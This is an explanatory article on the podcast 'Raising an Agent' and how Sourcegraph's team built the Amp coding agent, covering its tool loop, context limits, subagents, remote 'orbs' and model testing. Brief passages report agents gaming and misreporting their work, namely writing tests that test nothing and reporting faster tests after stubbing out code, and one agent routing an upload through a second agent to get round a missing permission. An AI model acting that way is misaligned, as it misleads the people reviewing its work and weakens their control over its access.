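# "Raising an Agent": Thorsten Ball and Quinn Slack's podcast on building Amp

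## What is "Raising an Agent", and who made it?

*Raising an Agent* is a podcast about building Amp, an AI agent that writes and changes software. Its regular speakers are the programmer Thorsten Ball and Quinn Slack, who was chief executive of the software company Sourcegraph when the series began on 6 March 2025. Eight episodes, totaling about five and a half hours, came out that year while a small team at Sourcegraph turned a rough prototype into a product anyone could sign up for. The podcast came back in January 2026 and was still running that November. By then Amp had become a separate company led by Slack.

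An agent, in this sense, is a language model that can call tools in a loop to act on its surroundings, until it stops or someone stops it. A language model alone, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only takes in and produces text. With one tool that edits files and another that runs commands, it can change a program, try the result and correct it.

### Ball, Slack and Sourcegraph

Slack and Beyang Liu founded Sourcegraph in 2013, according to a profile by AI Engineer, which organises conferences for people who build with AI. Sourcegraph sold code search. Large companies may own far more code than fits on one laptop, and the product let their programmers search all of it, jump from a use of a function to its definition, and find everything else that depends on that function. Amazon, Uber and Lyft were customers by 2021. In *A note from Dan*, Dan Adler (2025) gives the company's valuation as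 $2.6 billion. Adler joined in 2016, sold most of the first contracts and later succeeded Slack as chief executive.

Sourcegraph unveiled Cody, an AI assistant, in 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Sourcegraph*. Cody answers questions and completes lines of code in the programmer's editor, and Real Python's *Sourcegraph Cody* explains that it uses Sourcegraph's search to find relevant parts of the customer's code. So when Slack began work on an agent, the company's main product was code search, and Cody depended on it. An agent that could find code on its own raised doubts about whether either was still needed. In the third episode, he and Ball ask how much code search in its current form still matters, according to the notes in Sourcegraph's *Raising an Agent*.

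Ball wrote two books on how to build an interpreter and a compiler, the programs that run other programs or translate them for a machine. Readers were still bringing him copies to sign in 2026, when he gave the talk *Think Harder*. He has worked at Sourcegraph twice. In *Leaving Sourcegraph*, his farewell after the first time, he wrote that one of his biggest lessons was that engineering has to serve the business. He went to Zed, which makes a code editor, left around the end of 2024 and returned to Sourcegraph. *Agent, take the wheel*, an interview on the programming podcast Changelog, presents his return as a decision to work on Amp. But Ball wrote in *Joy and Curiosity 65*, a December 2025 issue of his newsletter, that when he left Zed he could not have imagined that going back would lead to a new product and a new company.

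### How the series began

Work on Amp started in February 2025. Ball and Slack recorded Amp's *Episode 1* (2025) two or three weeks later, while Slack was still fitting the project around his other duties. Ball announced the podcast as a "limited run" and called it a "diary of excitement".

The podcast was prompted by a feature that Ball had asked the prototype to add to itself. He wanted a record button that would let a programmer record a change made by hand and send it to a model, which would then make the same kind of change elsewhere. The agent wrote the feature, and Ball only had to point out something like a compiler error. When he tried it, the feature sent the model his edits as 60 or 70 lines of single-character changes. He was sure that no model would make sense of them, but the model did. About a day later, he decided that they had to record a podcast.

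Slack also wanted to use the podcast to be open about what did not work, since he and Ball used the tool all day and could fix it. From its first half-hour, the podcast was also a way to talk to customers about the team's product decisions. Slack hoped to explain these because he expected to remove features that users had grown used to, and change is hard on customers.

### From assistant to agent

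Models read and write text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of one, and their use is billed by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The harness is the program that supplies the model's instructions and tools and runs the loop. A tool call is the model's request for a program to do something, such as edit a file or run a command, and return the result.

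Suppose a user reports that invoices show the wrong date and asks for a fix. The model calls a search tool, and the harness runs the search and adds the matching lines to the conversation. The model reads them, then calls one tool to open one of the files, another to edit it, and a third to run the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation too, and the model edits again. Once the tests pass, the model replies to the user and the loop ends.

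In the first episode, Ball described a time he asked the Amp prototype to change a file. The edit tool rejected the call, probably because the model had sent its request in the wrong format. The harness, the program around the model, returned an error message. The model changed the request, but the tool rejected that too. The model then wrote the complete new text to a new file and ran a terminal command to replace the old file with it. Nobody on the team had programmed this workaround. Ball credited it to the model, Anthropic's Claude, and considered the harness fairly small. A month later, Ball's *How to Build an Agent* (2025) showed readers how to write a working agent in under 400 lines of code.

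Earlier assistants worked in one pass. The user typed a question, the software selected files that seemed relevant and gave them to the model, the model answered, and the user copied the answer into the code. Slack pointed out that if the software misclassified a question as being about the visible part of a website, it fetched those files and the model had no way to get others. He compared the model to a baby bird waiting for its mother to feed it, and Ball added that the bird had now grown up and could catch its own food. Ball had also come to think it odd that people typed two lines, received 300 lines of code and were disappointed when it failed, since hardly any human programmer writes 300 correct lines without once running them.

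Slack, the maker of Cody, admitted that many of his company's earlier mistakes with AI came from constraining the model too much. Adler, who now runs the search business, agrees that agents have replaced the one-pass method, but he argues that an agent without a good search tool can't find what it needs in a very large codebase. Each man's account of the change suits the product he sells, which is the agent for Slack and the search tool for Adler.

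### The episodes

The dates, lengths and subjects of the first ten episodes come from the feed that Sourcegraph set up for podcast apps.

| No. | Date | Speakers | Minutes | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 March 2025 | Ball, Slack | 29 | First surprises with the prototype |
| 2 | 13 March 2025 | Ball, Slack | 29 | How programming with an agent differs; pricing |
| 3 | 28 March 2025 | Ball, Slack | 36 | Reviewing the agent's code; the future of code search |
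| 4 | 4 April 2025 | Ball, Slack | 33 | Whether code keeps its value; where the agent fails |
| 5 | 14 May 2025 | Liu, Ball, Slack | 65 | How earlier predictions had turned out |
| 6 | 29 May 2025 | Ball, Slack | 35 | Anthropic's Claude 4 models; agents that call other agents |
| 7 | 22 July 2025 | Liu, Ball | 53 | Working habits; the limits of the context window |
| 8 | 21 August 2025 | Liu, Camden Cheek | 53 | How the team judges new models |
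| 9 | 22 January 2026 | Ball, Slack | 41 | Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and what follows |
| 10 | 5 February 2026 | Ball, Slack | 56 | The end of Amp's editor extension |

Some directories give later dates for the early episodes. Castbox's *Raising An Agent* lists 22 April 2025 for both the third and the fourth. The feed's dates are more believable because Ball opened Amp's *Episode 2* by calling it the second week of recording, which fits 13 March.

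The podcast was weekly for about a month. In the fifth episode, Liu interviews Slack and Ball about the five weeks since they last recorded. He talks with Ball alone in the seventh, and in the eighth, without Slack or Ball, he discusses new models with Cheek, a colleague on the Amp team. There were no new episodes for the next five months, though Slack and Ball appeared elsewhere, including in Latent Space's *Amp*, an interview that bills Ball as "Amp Dictator".

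A second season opened on 17 July 2026 with Amp's *The Local Dev Env is Dead* (2026), after the team spent several months rebuilding the product around agents that run in parallel, many on remote machines it calls orbs. The new episodes have titles instead of numbers, and most last close to an hour. The radio.at listing for Amp's *Raising An Agent* shows how the subject widened that autumn, from "What Is the Computer For Now?" in September to "The Company of the Future" in October. Amp's site had 18 episodes in late November 2026. In the newest, Ball and Slack discuss two launches and ask why anyone should still choose a product for its list of features.

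### Amp becomes a company

Amp first appeared in public almost anonymously. In *Sourcegraph's Amp Has Dropped the Waiting List*, Almaer remembers an unbranded web page that was closer to a manifesto than an advertisement, and needing a moment to work out that Sourcegraph was behind it. People had to join a waiting list to try the agent until May 2025, when Sourcegraph opened it to everyone, still as a research preview. Ball has since described Amp as one of the first coding agents, released a couple of weeks after Anthropic's Claude Code. Over the following months, Amp replaced Cody for individual programmers, and Cody remained as a product for large companies.

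On 2 December 2025 Sourcegraph and Amp announced that they would separate. Adler replaced Slack as chief executive of Sourcegraph, and Slack went on to lead Amp. In the founding statement, *Amp, Inc*, Kemper, Liu and colleagues describe the new company as an independent research lab that would learn how software development is changing by releasing products instead of writing papers. Twenty people signed as co-founders, including Slack, Ball, Liu and Cheek. They also said that Amp was profitable, but did not publish accounts.

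After the split, five investment firms, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, would keep seats on the boards of both Sourcegraph and Amp, according to Sourcegraph's notice in Glassdoor's *Sourcegraph Company Updates*. Amp has since changed its name, and Kemper, Liu and colleagues repeat the founding statement under the new name in *Amp Frontier Corporation*. The company has stayed small, with a team of 21 by October 2026.

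Before the separation, in 2025, Slack spoke on the podcast as the head of an established company, and Amp was an experiment inside it. By the time he introduced himself in Amp's *Episode 9* as a member of the Amp team, it had become his whole business, and Ball was a co-founder.

### Testimony from people with a product to sell

Ball and Slack report what they saw themselves, usually within days, and seldom measure anything. One of the most impressive stories in the first episode shows how far such reports can be relied on. Ball was demonstrating the prototype to another senior engineer on a program that handled logins. The program confirmed that he had signed in but printed "unknown" where his details should have been. The first attempt went wrong, and they restarted. The agent then wrote a lot of code, which crashed, so it added statements to print the values passing through the program.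 Ball ran it and pasted the output back, and the agent fixed the bug.

Neither engineer had known how to fix the problem, and Ball estimated that it would have taken him at least two hours. The model's work cost perhaps ten or fifteen dollars. Slack asked how Ball could know the fix was right if he didn't know the code. Ball replied that the fault had been visible on the screen and the program now worked. That is good evidence that the symptom went away, but only weak evidence that the repair was sound. The saving also depends on Ball's guess about how long the fix would have taken him.

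The hosts are candid about failure, as promised, but with a slant in the agent's favour. Slack admitted that one stretch of work on the server code had been a slog, and that the prototype gave him little help until he did about a tenth of the work by hand and had the agent continue. Ball closed the same episode with a story that had delighted him. The agent was updating every place that used a certain function, had trouble with about the third, and wrote a script to do the rest. The script failed too, but Ball offered the story as proof of how resourceful the agent is.

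The numbers that do appear are mostly passing estimates. Slack said the pair had spent "probably" a thousand dollars on the model in less than a month. According to the notes to the eighth episode, the team often gives informal impressions of new models more weight than benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. People who use a tool all day may well notice things that a benchmark misses, but outsiders can't check their impressions.

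The speakers do not hide their commercial interest. In Amp's *When Tokens Flow Like Electricity* (2026), Slack warned companies that they would lose money by building their own substitute for Amp. Yet Ball had just used a single prompt to build a bug tracker instead of buying one, and Slack himself asked why the same reasoning did not apply to Amp. He answered that programmers now spend their working day with the agent and very little of it in the bug tracker, so the agent has to be good. He may be right, but this answer also helps him keep his customers. The company also has some reason, though a less obvious one, to stay on good terms with the laboratories whose models it praises or rejects. Slack mentioned in the first episode that it gets early access to new models, with about two weeks to prepare before the launch.

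The old episodes are still online with their dates, including the ones that have aged badly. In March 2025, Slack argued that a flat-rate business would struggle to serve both weekend hobbyists and professional programmers. In the summer of 2026, Ball added "Yes, you read that right" after telling readers of *Joy and Curiosity 92* that Amp now had subscriptions.

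## How does the agent they describe work, and how did they choose its tools?

When the edit tool rejected Claude's request in the first episode, the Amp prototype had no code for recovering from a failed edit. It had only the loop, which Ball set out in full a month later in *How to Build an Agent*. Each tool in his program has four parts: a name, a description in plain English, a list of the inputs it accepts, and the function that does the work. The harness sends the first three to the model and runs the fourth itself. In a loop of this kind, the failed edit goes as follows:

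1. The harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, together with the tool descriptions. It has to send everything each time, because Anthropic's server keeps no memory of earlier requests.
2. The model replies with a call to the edit tool. Ball thought that Claude had sent a plain string of text where the tool expected a structured object.
3. The harness looks up the tool by name, runs it and gets an error.
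4. The harness adds the error message to the conversation and returns to step 1, without waiting for the user.

The second failed edit and Claude's workaround followed the same steps. The loop pauses for the user only when the model's reply contains no tool call.

Ball first wrote the post for people inside the company, who kept asking how Amp copes with a missing command or a failed edit. In Amp's *Episode 5* (2025), he recalled telling them that it just passes the error text to the model. He said in the same episode that the program in the post is 300 lines long. The post itself gives the length as fewer than 400 lines near the top and as "300 lines of code and three tools" at the end. Most of the code is boilerplate. In the Hacker News discussion of Geoffrey Huntley's *How to build a coding agent*, a member of the Princeton team behind SWE-bench, a standard test of bug fixing, reported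 an agent of about 100 lines.

The unprogrammed recovery is also easy to believe because others have seen the same thing. In *You Should Write An Agent*, an essay on the hosting company Fly.io's site, a model can use ping, a command that checks whether another computer answers. When asked about the connection to Google, the model tries three addresses, though nobody wrote a loop to do that.

A working loop is a long way from a product. In *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, Ronacher (2025) found that ready-made toolkits break down once an agent uses real tools, and that failures derail the loop unless they are strictly isolated. Ball always acknowledged that building a product takes "elbow grease". In 2026 the team rebuilt Amp with the tools, the interface and the loop in three separate places. Ball then called it, in *joy and curiosity 85*, one of the most elaborate systems he had ever worked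 on.

### When do the builders know better than the model?

If the model can work around an error by itself, any rule the builders add may block a solution that would have worked. Slack regretted constraining earlier models, but in the podcast's first episode he also wanted to force the agent to check its work before continuing. The agent sometimes skipped this check even when the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every conversation, required it.

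Instructions had other limits too. Claude 3.7 tended to leave a comment wherever it had deleted code, and it kept doing so even after one user wrote a rules file that forbade it several times. Slack wasn't sure that removing the comments would be an improvement, since they might help the model keep track of what it had done. The team also tried telling the agent to ask the user when it was unsure, but then people complained about the questions.

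Ball wanted the team to remove whatever it built around the model once the model could work without it, like a splint on a healed leg. That rule is sensible for a product whose main component changes every few months, but it doesn't settle which supports are worth building in the meantime. Ball and Slack were most willing to overrule the model about feedback.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the agent receives the results of its work, such as compiler errors or test results, and uses them to correct mistakes. Ball's example was Svelte, a toolkit for building web pages. A model trained on version 4 will write version 4 code in a version 5 project. The code looks fine, so the model has no reason to change it unless it receives the compiler's output. Languages with strict type systems help because their compilers catch more mistakes. A build that prints eight harmless warnings makes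 correction harder, since the model can't distinguish them from real problems.

The agent can also look at a running program. Ball once had it check a Space Invaders game in a browser. It pressed the space bar to start the game and fired at an alien. Liu (2025), in *The emerging skillset of wielding coding agents*, describes a more ordinary use, in which the agent changes one part of a web page, opens only that part in a browser, takes a snapshot and revises.

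Slack estimated that in 90% of the failures he saw, the agent was not running the build. His sample was mostly people who had shared a disappointing thread (one conversation with Amp, including its tool calls). The diagnosis suits Slack because it attributes the failures to the customer's setup rather than to Amp, but it is easy to check.

The agent did not reliably run the right check. In Amp's *Episode 3* (2025), Ball and Slack described a text file in their code base that explained how to run the tests. The agent still sometimes ran every test in a subproject, got file paths wrong, or hung because it had started the test program in a mode that waits for keyboard input. Ball had learned to tell it in advance which command to run after each step. Slack thought 80% reliability was acceptable for a first draft of code but useless for a step repeated at every change.

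Slack proposed a small conventional program that would look at which files had changed and pick the tests to run. Ball doubted that this was easy. Slack conceded that finding the smallest sufficient set of tests is hard in a code base the size of Meta's, but their own had seven subprojects, and a change to the server should simply trigger the server's tests.

By the fifth episode he had extended the idea to hooks, which are fixed checks that fire when a known mistake appears. If the model tries to write a line of Svelte 4 code, the harness interrupts with a message that the project uses Svelte 5. Another hook could require permission before the agent touches any file that handles logins. A rule in the system prompt takes up room in every conversation, while a hook adds nothing until the mistake occurs. Once a new model stops making the mistake, the hook never fires again, so it meets Ball's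 splint test. Hooks only work for mistakes that someone has already seen and can describe as a pattern.

### Why a few tools beat a hundred

Amp's first prototype had two tools for searching code, one by exact keyword and one by meaning. When Ball asked for an animation in a particular style, the model searched for the style's name by keyword, then switched to searching by meaning to find how the project defined animations in general. Nobody had told it when to use each tool. Ball concluded that a small set of tools, with descriptions tuned to one another, would work better than a large set.

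Users could already give an agent many tools. They were connecting several MCP servers at a time, which are add-ons that give a model outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The harness sends the model a description of every tool. In May 2025, Ball said GitHub's server had about 40 tools. That August, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *too many model context protocol servers and LLM allocations*, passed on an estimate by Huntley, an early Amp user, that the server had 93 tools, which took up 55,000 tokens. Huntley estimated that an agent such as Amp had about 176,000 tokens to work with after its own system prompt, so this one server used nearly a third of them before the user typed anything.

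Agents also mix up similar tools. GitHub's server had commands for writing files to the copy of the code stored on GitHub. Slack had seen an agent confuse them with the tool for writing files on the user's machine and put its changes straight into the main version of the project. Other servers split tasks into awkward steps. The server for the messaging app Slack made the model list all the channels and find the right identifier before it could do anything in one of them. Models are also best at using the kinds of tools they were trained on, which Quinn Slack suspected were mostly simple ones, such as a tool for editing files.

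None of this counts against the protocol itself, because some MCP servers give the model an ability it lacks, whereas GitHub's duplicated one it already had. Amp recommended a server for controlling the browser, and a colleague who does all his work, including email, in the text editor Emacs built one that connected the agent to Emacs. The agent then found an old email on request.

### The arithmetic of the context window

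Tool descriptions matter this much because they share the context window with everything else, including the model's answer. In mid-2025 Amp ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with a window of 200,000 tokens. Amp reserved 32,000 for output, which left 168,000 for the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's messages, every file the agent opened and every error it caused. A thread that Ball showed in Amp's *Episode 7* (2025) had used 85,000 tokens, about half of what was available.

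Liu said in that episode that quality falls when the context window is 60 to 70% full, and that the model begins to behave almost drunkenly. In his talk he put the decline at 120,000 to 130,000 tokens, which matches the earlier figure if he was counting against the full 200,000, and the erratic behavior at around 170,000. In *I dream about AI subagents; they whisper to me while I'm asleep*, Huntley placed the drop for the older Claude 3.7 at 147,000 to 152,000, where tool calls began to fail. These are impressions from daily use, and Liu gave no test or measure of quality. He attributed the decline to models seeing too few texts of that length in training. Ball added that everything in the window influences the answer, so a request about a database suffers if half the window is about the design of a web page.

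Context windows have since grown. In *Subagents*, Willison puts the usual maximum at around 1,000,000 tokens but notes that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. That supports Liu's general point but undermines his percentage, because 60% of a million-token window would be 600,000 tokens, far above 200,000.

For a while, Amp gave its users similar advice. It raised its context limit with Sonnet 4 to 432,000 tokens and two weeks later to a million, but in *1,000,000 Tokens* it told users not to fill the space for most tasks and promised a notice at 20%. When it later introduced a million-token mode, it said in *Large Mode* that "using it never is totally fine". Metcalf (2025), in *200k Tokens Is Plenty*, described how a team member had instead built one feature in 13 linked threads that averaged about 80,000 tokens, with roughly one thread for each change.

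That practice lasted only a few months more. The 2026 rebuild relied on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue in less space. Amp already had some compaction in 2025, but it took until the rebuild for the team to think that models could do it well enough not to lose track afterwards. In Amp's *The Local Dev Env is Dead*, Ball recalled colleagues declaring after about a week that they would never manage context by hand again, and he no longer cared how large the context window was. The team dropped "handoff", a popular feature for carrying work from one thread to the next. A full window may still cause problems, but with compaction the software manages the context instead of the user.

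### Agents that call agents

Before compaction worked well, the team saved context space mainly by using subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent calls as a tool, and it has its own context window. Ball built one for search in one day in March 2025. The main agent sends it a question, such as how the server handles logins, and the subagent searches, opens files and returns a short report. If it reads 15 obsolete files of 500 lines each along the way, none of that text enters the main agent's context window. If the report is wrong, the main agent can call it again, and the new search starts with an empty window.

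Building this in a day was awkward for a company that sold code search. Before rejoining, Ball had told Slack that customers paid Sourcegraph for answers about their code, not for a search box. He imagined executives paying a great deal for a button that summoned the ghost of a senior engineer. Slack largely agreed. The agent took far longer than a conventional search, which took about 200 milliseconds, but Slack pointed out that a person with a question runs one search after another anyway, and the agent now did that for them. Both thought the agent's reports were usually good, but neither compared them with what a programmer would find using the existing product, which was the comparison a customer would care about.

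Subagents that could also change files took longer to prove useful. Ball (2025), in *Agents for the Agent*, admits that earlier kinds were never useful, often because Claude 3.7 did the work itself instead of calling them. Claude Sonnet 4 did call them. Ball reported in Amp's *Episode 6* (2025) that when he asked it to remove an obsolete line from the blog posts in a folder, it found 36 posts and divided them among four subagents. Each subagent had a full context window of 168,000 tokens, so one that repeatedly failed to edit a file would fill only its own window. Ball guessed that the main agent would finish such a job with about 20% of its window used.

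A third kind, the "oracle", at first used a different model, OpenAI's o3. Ball thought o3 was better than Claude at analysis and debugging but less suited to routine tool calls, and he disliked copying code into ChatGPT to consult it. Amp had no menu for choosing a model, so he made o3 a subagent that could read files but not change them. When Claude's code for handling an interrupt signal looked clumsy to him, he told Claude to ask the oracle. Claude wrote out the question and listed the relevant files, o3 suggested a neater method, and Claude put it into the code. OpenAI's GPT-5 later replaced o3 as the oracle, according to Amp's *GPT-5 Oracle*.

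Every subagent needs its own system prompt and model calls, so Ball saw no point in using one just to limit a log to its last 50 lines. The user also sees less of what happens when a subagent does the work. In 2025 the user couldn't correct a subagent while it ran, so Ball kept them for simple, self-contained jobs. Even those could go wrong. He once had several subagents speed up a slow set of tests, and the agent reported that the tests were much faster, but it had put stand-ins in place of parts of the program that it should have left alone.

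In *Building an internal agent*, a developer recalls often thinking that subagents were necessary and then finding a more natural alternative, though subagents eventually proved useful. Amp kept its subagents and loosened the restrictions on them. By July 2026, its agents could start other agents on any connected machine and exchange messages and files with them. That month, Ball wrote about an agent on a remote machine that lacked permission to upload a file. It asked him to start Amp on his own computer, which had the permission, then sent the file to a second agent there and asked it to do the upload. Ball was delighted, but a company's security team might be concerned, even though he had agreed to it.

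### From background agents to orbs

A background agent works on a remote machine while the user does something else. Slack's usual example was starting one from his phone at his child's soccer game. In the sixth episode, he and Ball discussed what that machine needs. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, both newly released, gave the agent a full build environment, with everything needed to compile and run the program, but Slack called this a "false promise".

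Slack argued mainly that companies neglect a third environment. They already maintain one on their programmers' computers and another for continuous integration (CI), the automated tests that run on a server when someone submits a change. The third may match the programmers' computers when someone sets it up, but then a colleague changes something and it no longer does. Slack thought that perhaps only Meta and Google had ever got cloud development right, at enormous expense. He wanted the agent to submit its change, read the CI results and try again. A build environment could come later if CI proved too slow.

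This seemed at odds with the hosts' enthusiasm for quick feedback. Ball argued that a delay matters less when nobody is watching, and said he would send off only tasks that needed little help from a compiler.

Thirteen months later Amp launched orbs, which are full build environments. According to Amp's *Agents in Orbs*, each new thread gets a fresh machine with 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory, at $1.66 an hour. The agent can install software there, run the whole application and test it in a browser. In *Putting an Agent in an Orb*, Ball (2026) lists what Amp's own code base needed for this. A 428-line script installs the right tools, starts a database and fills it with test users. Special web addresses let the agent sign in as any of these users, because login pages had been stopping it since the earliest episodes. Another 41 files contain instructions for different parts of the code.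 Ball had predicted in March 2025 that programmers would adapt their code bases to suit agents, as his own team later did.

So Amp reversed its position. Slack had allowed that a build environment might come later as an optimization, but by July 2026 he and Ball wanted the remote machine to replace the programmer's own. Ball called CI "bonkers" because it repeats tests that have just passed in a clean orb. Slack was more careful and noted the case for testing how different people's changes work together.

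They gave two main reasons for the change. Models had become much better at checking their own work, and programmers who no longer type code don't miss their editors and shortcuts. The second reason addresses one of Slack's objections from 2025, that editor extensions and other small tools never quite worked in the cloud. His worry about drift goes away only if the whole team moves into orbs and has a single environment to maintain. He admitted that a company using several rival agents would have the same problem again, which is also a reason to buy only Amp. Some customers objected that their programs depend on 15 services or a private network. Ball replied that the agent could write most of the setup script, and he had shown one customer a 50-line example. Ball still worked locally when a task needed sensitive credentials, such as access to the live database.

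Ball still believed in feedback after the reversal. In *What I Want to Tell You About Orbs*, Ball (2026) tells the agent to prove that its work is correct, and it spends up to half an hour testing before returning screenshots or a video. That is far more checking than the prototype did. But the agent that writes the code also chooses the tests and the pictures, so it is still reporting on its own work, much as the earlier agent did when it reported that the test suite was faster.

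## What did each new model change, and how fast did they say agents were improving?

In March 2025 the prototype sometimes wrote tests that tested nothing, as two examples from the podcast's second episode show. Slack found a test that began by replacing what it was supposed to check with a stand-in. Ball asked the agent which code he should disable to make its new test fail, disabled that code, and the test still passed. By July 2026, Ball's agents could start the application, reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm that it was gone. He and Slack attribute most of this improvement to the models.

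### From Claude 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4

The prototype began on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet within about two weeks. In the podcast's first episode, Ball and Slack were surprised by how little they had to add.

Claude 3.7 did best when a change stayed in one part of the program. Ball could paste in a screenshot with an arrow pointing at something ugly, and the agent would restyle it. It had more trouble with changes that crossed several layers. Ball once asked for a command that would copy the text selected in the editor into Amp's prompt box. The agent searched the web page for the box, which Ball thought was the wrong approach. He had it write down everything it had learned, then gave the file to a fresh agent and told it that somebody else had done the work. The second agent listed seven improvements and made them all, and the command worked. Ball, who had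 not yet read the new code, concluded that the user still needed a feel for how a program should fit together.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Amp switched to it a day later, after some weeks of trials. Ball gave it a job he thought the older Claude would have botched. Amp's screen showed only that a subagent was working, and he wanted a live list of the subagent's messages and tool calls, each changing from queued to running to done. Sonnet 4 wrote nearly all the code to carry this data from the subagent to the user's screen but left out one connection at the end, which Ball blamed on his own prompt.

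Slack reported the same improvement in the sixth episode. He said the model could implement a feature across the server, client, shared code and tests, though he had not formally tested this himself. Ball had spent months telling users that their tasks were too big, but after a week with Sonnet 4 he noticed that his own idea of "too big" had changed.

The new model also called subagents that Claude 3.7 had mostly ignored. Slack thought Anthropic had trained it to do so. A lab has to guess, perhaps six to nine months ahead, how people will be using tools when its next model comes out. He compared this to choosing the strains for a flu vaccine.

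### The grain of the model

Amp's team uses "the grain of the model" to mean habits that come from training and that prompts barely change. Claude 3.7's comments about deleted code were one such habit. Sonnet 4's new habits were emojis and long summaries of its work, and the team's instructions to leave them out had little effect. Slack worried that fighting a trained habit would waste intelligence the model needed for the task. Camden Cheek, the colleague who tests new models, found a use for the summaries. Amp turned the files and symbols they named into links, and Ball began clicking the links to check the agent's work.

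A model's tendencies can make an improvement look like a step back. Liu recalled in the podcast's fifth episode that Claude 3.5 followed users' rules exactly, while 3.7 was better with tools but more likely to ignore the rules and keep going. People who had written long lists of rules for other coding tools tended to think 3.7 was worse.

Ball found Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro smarter in some ways, but in Amp it would explain what it was going to do and then not do it. It sometimes printed the entire new file in the conversation before an edit, which used extra tokens and gave the user more to read. When it ran into an error, it tended to leave the problem to the user. Ball's test case was a request to restart a web server. Claude would look for the server in the usual places and, if necessary, trace the running process back to its program file.

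Ball guessed that the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a lab rewards a model for good attempts. He reasoned that it is fairly easy to reward steps towards a finished to-do app, and much harder to reward a sensible reaction to an unexpected error. He said he had never done this kind of training himself.

For a short time, Amp users could switch to Gemini as the main model. Cheek explains in Amp's *Episode 8* (2025) that the team removed the option because Gemini struggled to navigate existing code, though it could quickly build a new website from one prompt. It also made formatting mistakes in its tool calls that could end a run, so a user might come back from a coffee break to find that the agent had stopped at the second step.

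Small error rates compound over long runs. Liu used the example of a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. If nothing repairs a failed step, such a model completes ten steps in a row about 82% of the time, and fifty about 36%. Claude often detected an error and found another way, whereas Gemini's errors accumulated. Cheek rejected Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder, two models with freely downloadable weights, for the same reason. They completed about four out of five small jobs but none of the larger tasks made up of those jobs.

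### The argument against a model selector

In the first episode, Slack ruled out a model selector, the menu most coding tools have for choosing a model. He said that most tools gave every model the same generic instructions and that nobody knew how much this reduced quality. Ball gave the example of Aider, an older coding tool. Its author had chosen a format for one model's edits, but the people who had trained the model told him it also knew another of his formats, and it did better when he switched. If even the edit format matters, a tool that offers 17 models, the number Slack liked to use, has to tune its agent separately for each one.

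The best evidence for this came from OpenAI's GPT-5. When Cheek first connected it to Amp, it was "kind of awful". Amp's system prompt strongly emphasized short answers because Claude didn't readily follow that instruction, but GPT-5 did, and replied in about four words. It also sent the search subagent long questions where Claude had sent keywords, which made the searches slow. After a couple of weeks of tuning, Cheek could use GPT-5 for his daily work, and Amp offered it as an alternative main model in August 2025. Anyone who had picked it from a menu on the first day would have been testing GPT-5 with instructions written for Claude.

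Another reason Slack gave was that menus and settings are hard to take away. If users build their routines around a model's weaknesses, they will object when a better model makes those routines useless. He was wary of elaborate rules and custom modes for the same reason, and even Amp's prompt box was a plain text field. In January 2026 he also said the team would learn very little from a selector, since everyone would be using a different combination. Avoiding that problem benefits Amp more than its users, though Ball argued that most programmers have better things to do than compare seven models.

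By then Amp let users choose between a "rush" mode for small, quick changes and a "smart" mode for ordinary work, and the team was preparing a "deep" mode for long, unsupervised jobs. Liu had predicted in May 2025 that users would come to select an agent rather than a model, and the modes fit that description because the team can tune the tools and instructions for each one. Slack had also been careful at the time not to rule out offering a choice.

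But the modes conflict with part of the original argument. In May 2025, Ball asked why anyone would let a user switch to an obviously worse model, such as Anthropic's small Haiku. Rush mode uses a smaller model because it is faster and cheaper. Users also have to judge which mode suits which job, although leaving out a model menu was supposed to spare them that decision.

### How the team tests a model

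Cheek uses published benchmarks only to decide whether a model is worth his time, a stage Liu compared to a phone interview. Cheek then makes the model Amp's main agent and does his own work with it, even if he expects to give it only a minor role later, because he would never see its quirks if it worked in the background.

He then tries some standard tasks. He tells Amp to fix a reported bug in an open-source project he maintains, or gives it a long checklist. He watches how it divides a large job and which tools it picks, and he runs the tasks many times, adjusting the prompts as he goes. He also likes to measure things such as the number of tool calls, response times and lines of code, which can confirm or correct a vague impression.

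He argues against relying on scores because a fixed test measures only what its author thought to look for. GPT-5 rarely called Amp's search subagent, so it would have done badly on a test of that skill. Instead, it ran several searches at once, and the results were fine. Engineers at Anthropic describe a similar case: Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a test about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

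Cheek and Liu named some of the method's weaknesses. Cheek has to change his tasks whenever a new model arrives, which he admitted "kind of defeats the purpose". Liu said it is tempting to rewrite a test when a model feels good to use but fails it. Cheek was also so used to Claude's habits that GPT-5 frustrated him at first just because it behaved differently.

Slack himself had made the most serious objection when he criticized users who tried a prompt once in Amp and once in a rival product, then declared a winner. He said this was like rolling dice, and that winning at blackjack doesn't make you smart. His objection also applies to the hosts' own stories, including the one about the progress display that Sonnet 4 built for Ball. Anthropic's engineers run each test several times because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Cheek's repeated runs partly meet the objection, but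 he tunes Amp between them, so a model that gets more of his attention will probably look better.

The team seems to have moved towards more systematic testing since then. Amp's episode descriptions from the second half of 2026 mention running simple tests in orbs and using production data to improve the agent.

### From assistant to factory

Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out a week apart in November 2025. Slack said in the podcast's ninth episode that before then, many people felt progress had slowed, and the rival tools Cursor and Windsurf were trying out fast, weaker models for programmers who wanted to stay closely involved. He thought the new models had made most of those ideas obsolete.

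Ball could now hand over more work at once. Instead of directing an agent step by step, he could ask for a finished result, and the agent would check its work, fix problems and try again. He admitted that he had been too hesitant when he said on the podcast that work would remain a back-and-forth between one person and an agent. His new slogan was "the assistant is dead, long live the factory". In the factory, people send in tasks from anywhere, and agents finish them without supervision and return some proof that the result works.

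The results in that episode's examples depended as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. Ball was writing a terminal program that displayed characters incorrectly, and he kept sending the agent screenshots. Then he had the agent add an option to save a screenshot to a file. After that, the agent could run the program, look at the screenshot and fix the program without him. Ball concluded that people often blame the model when the code base lacks a way for it to check its work.

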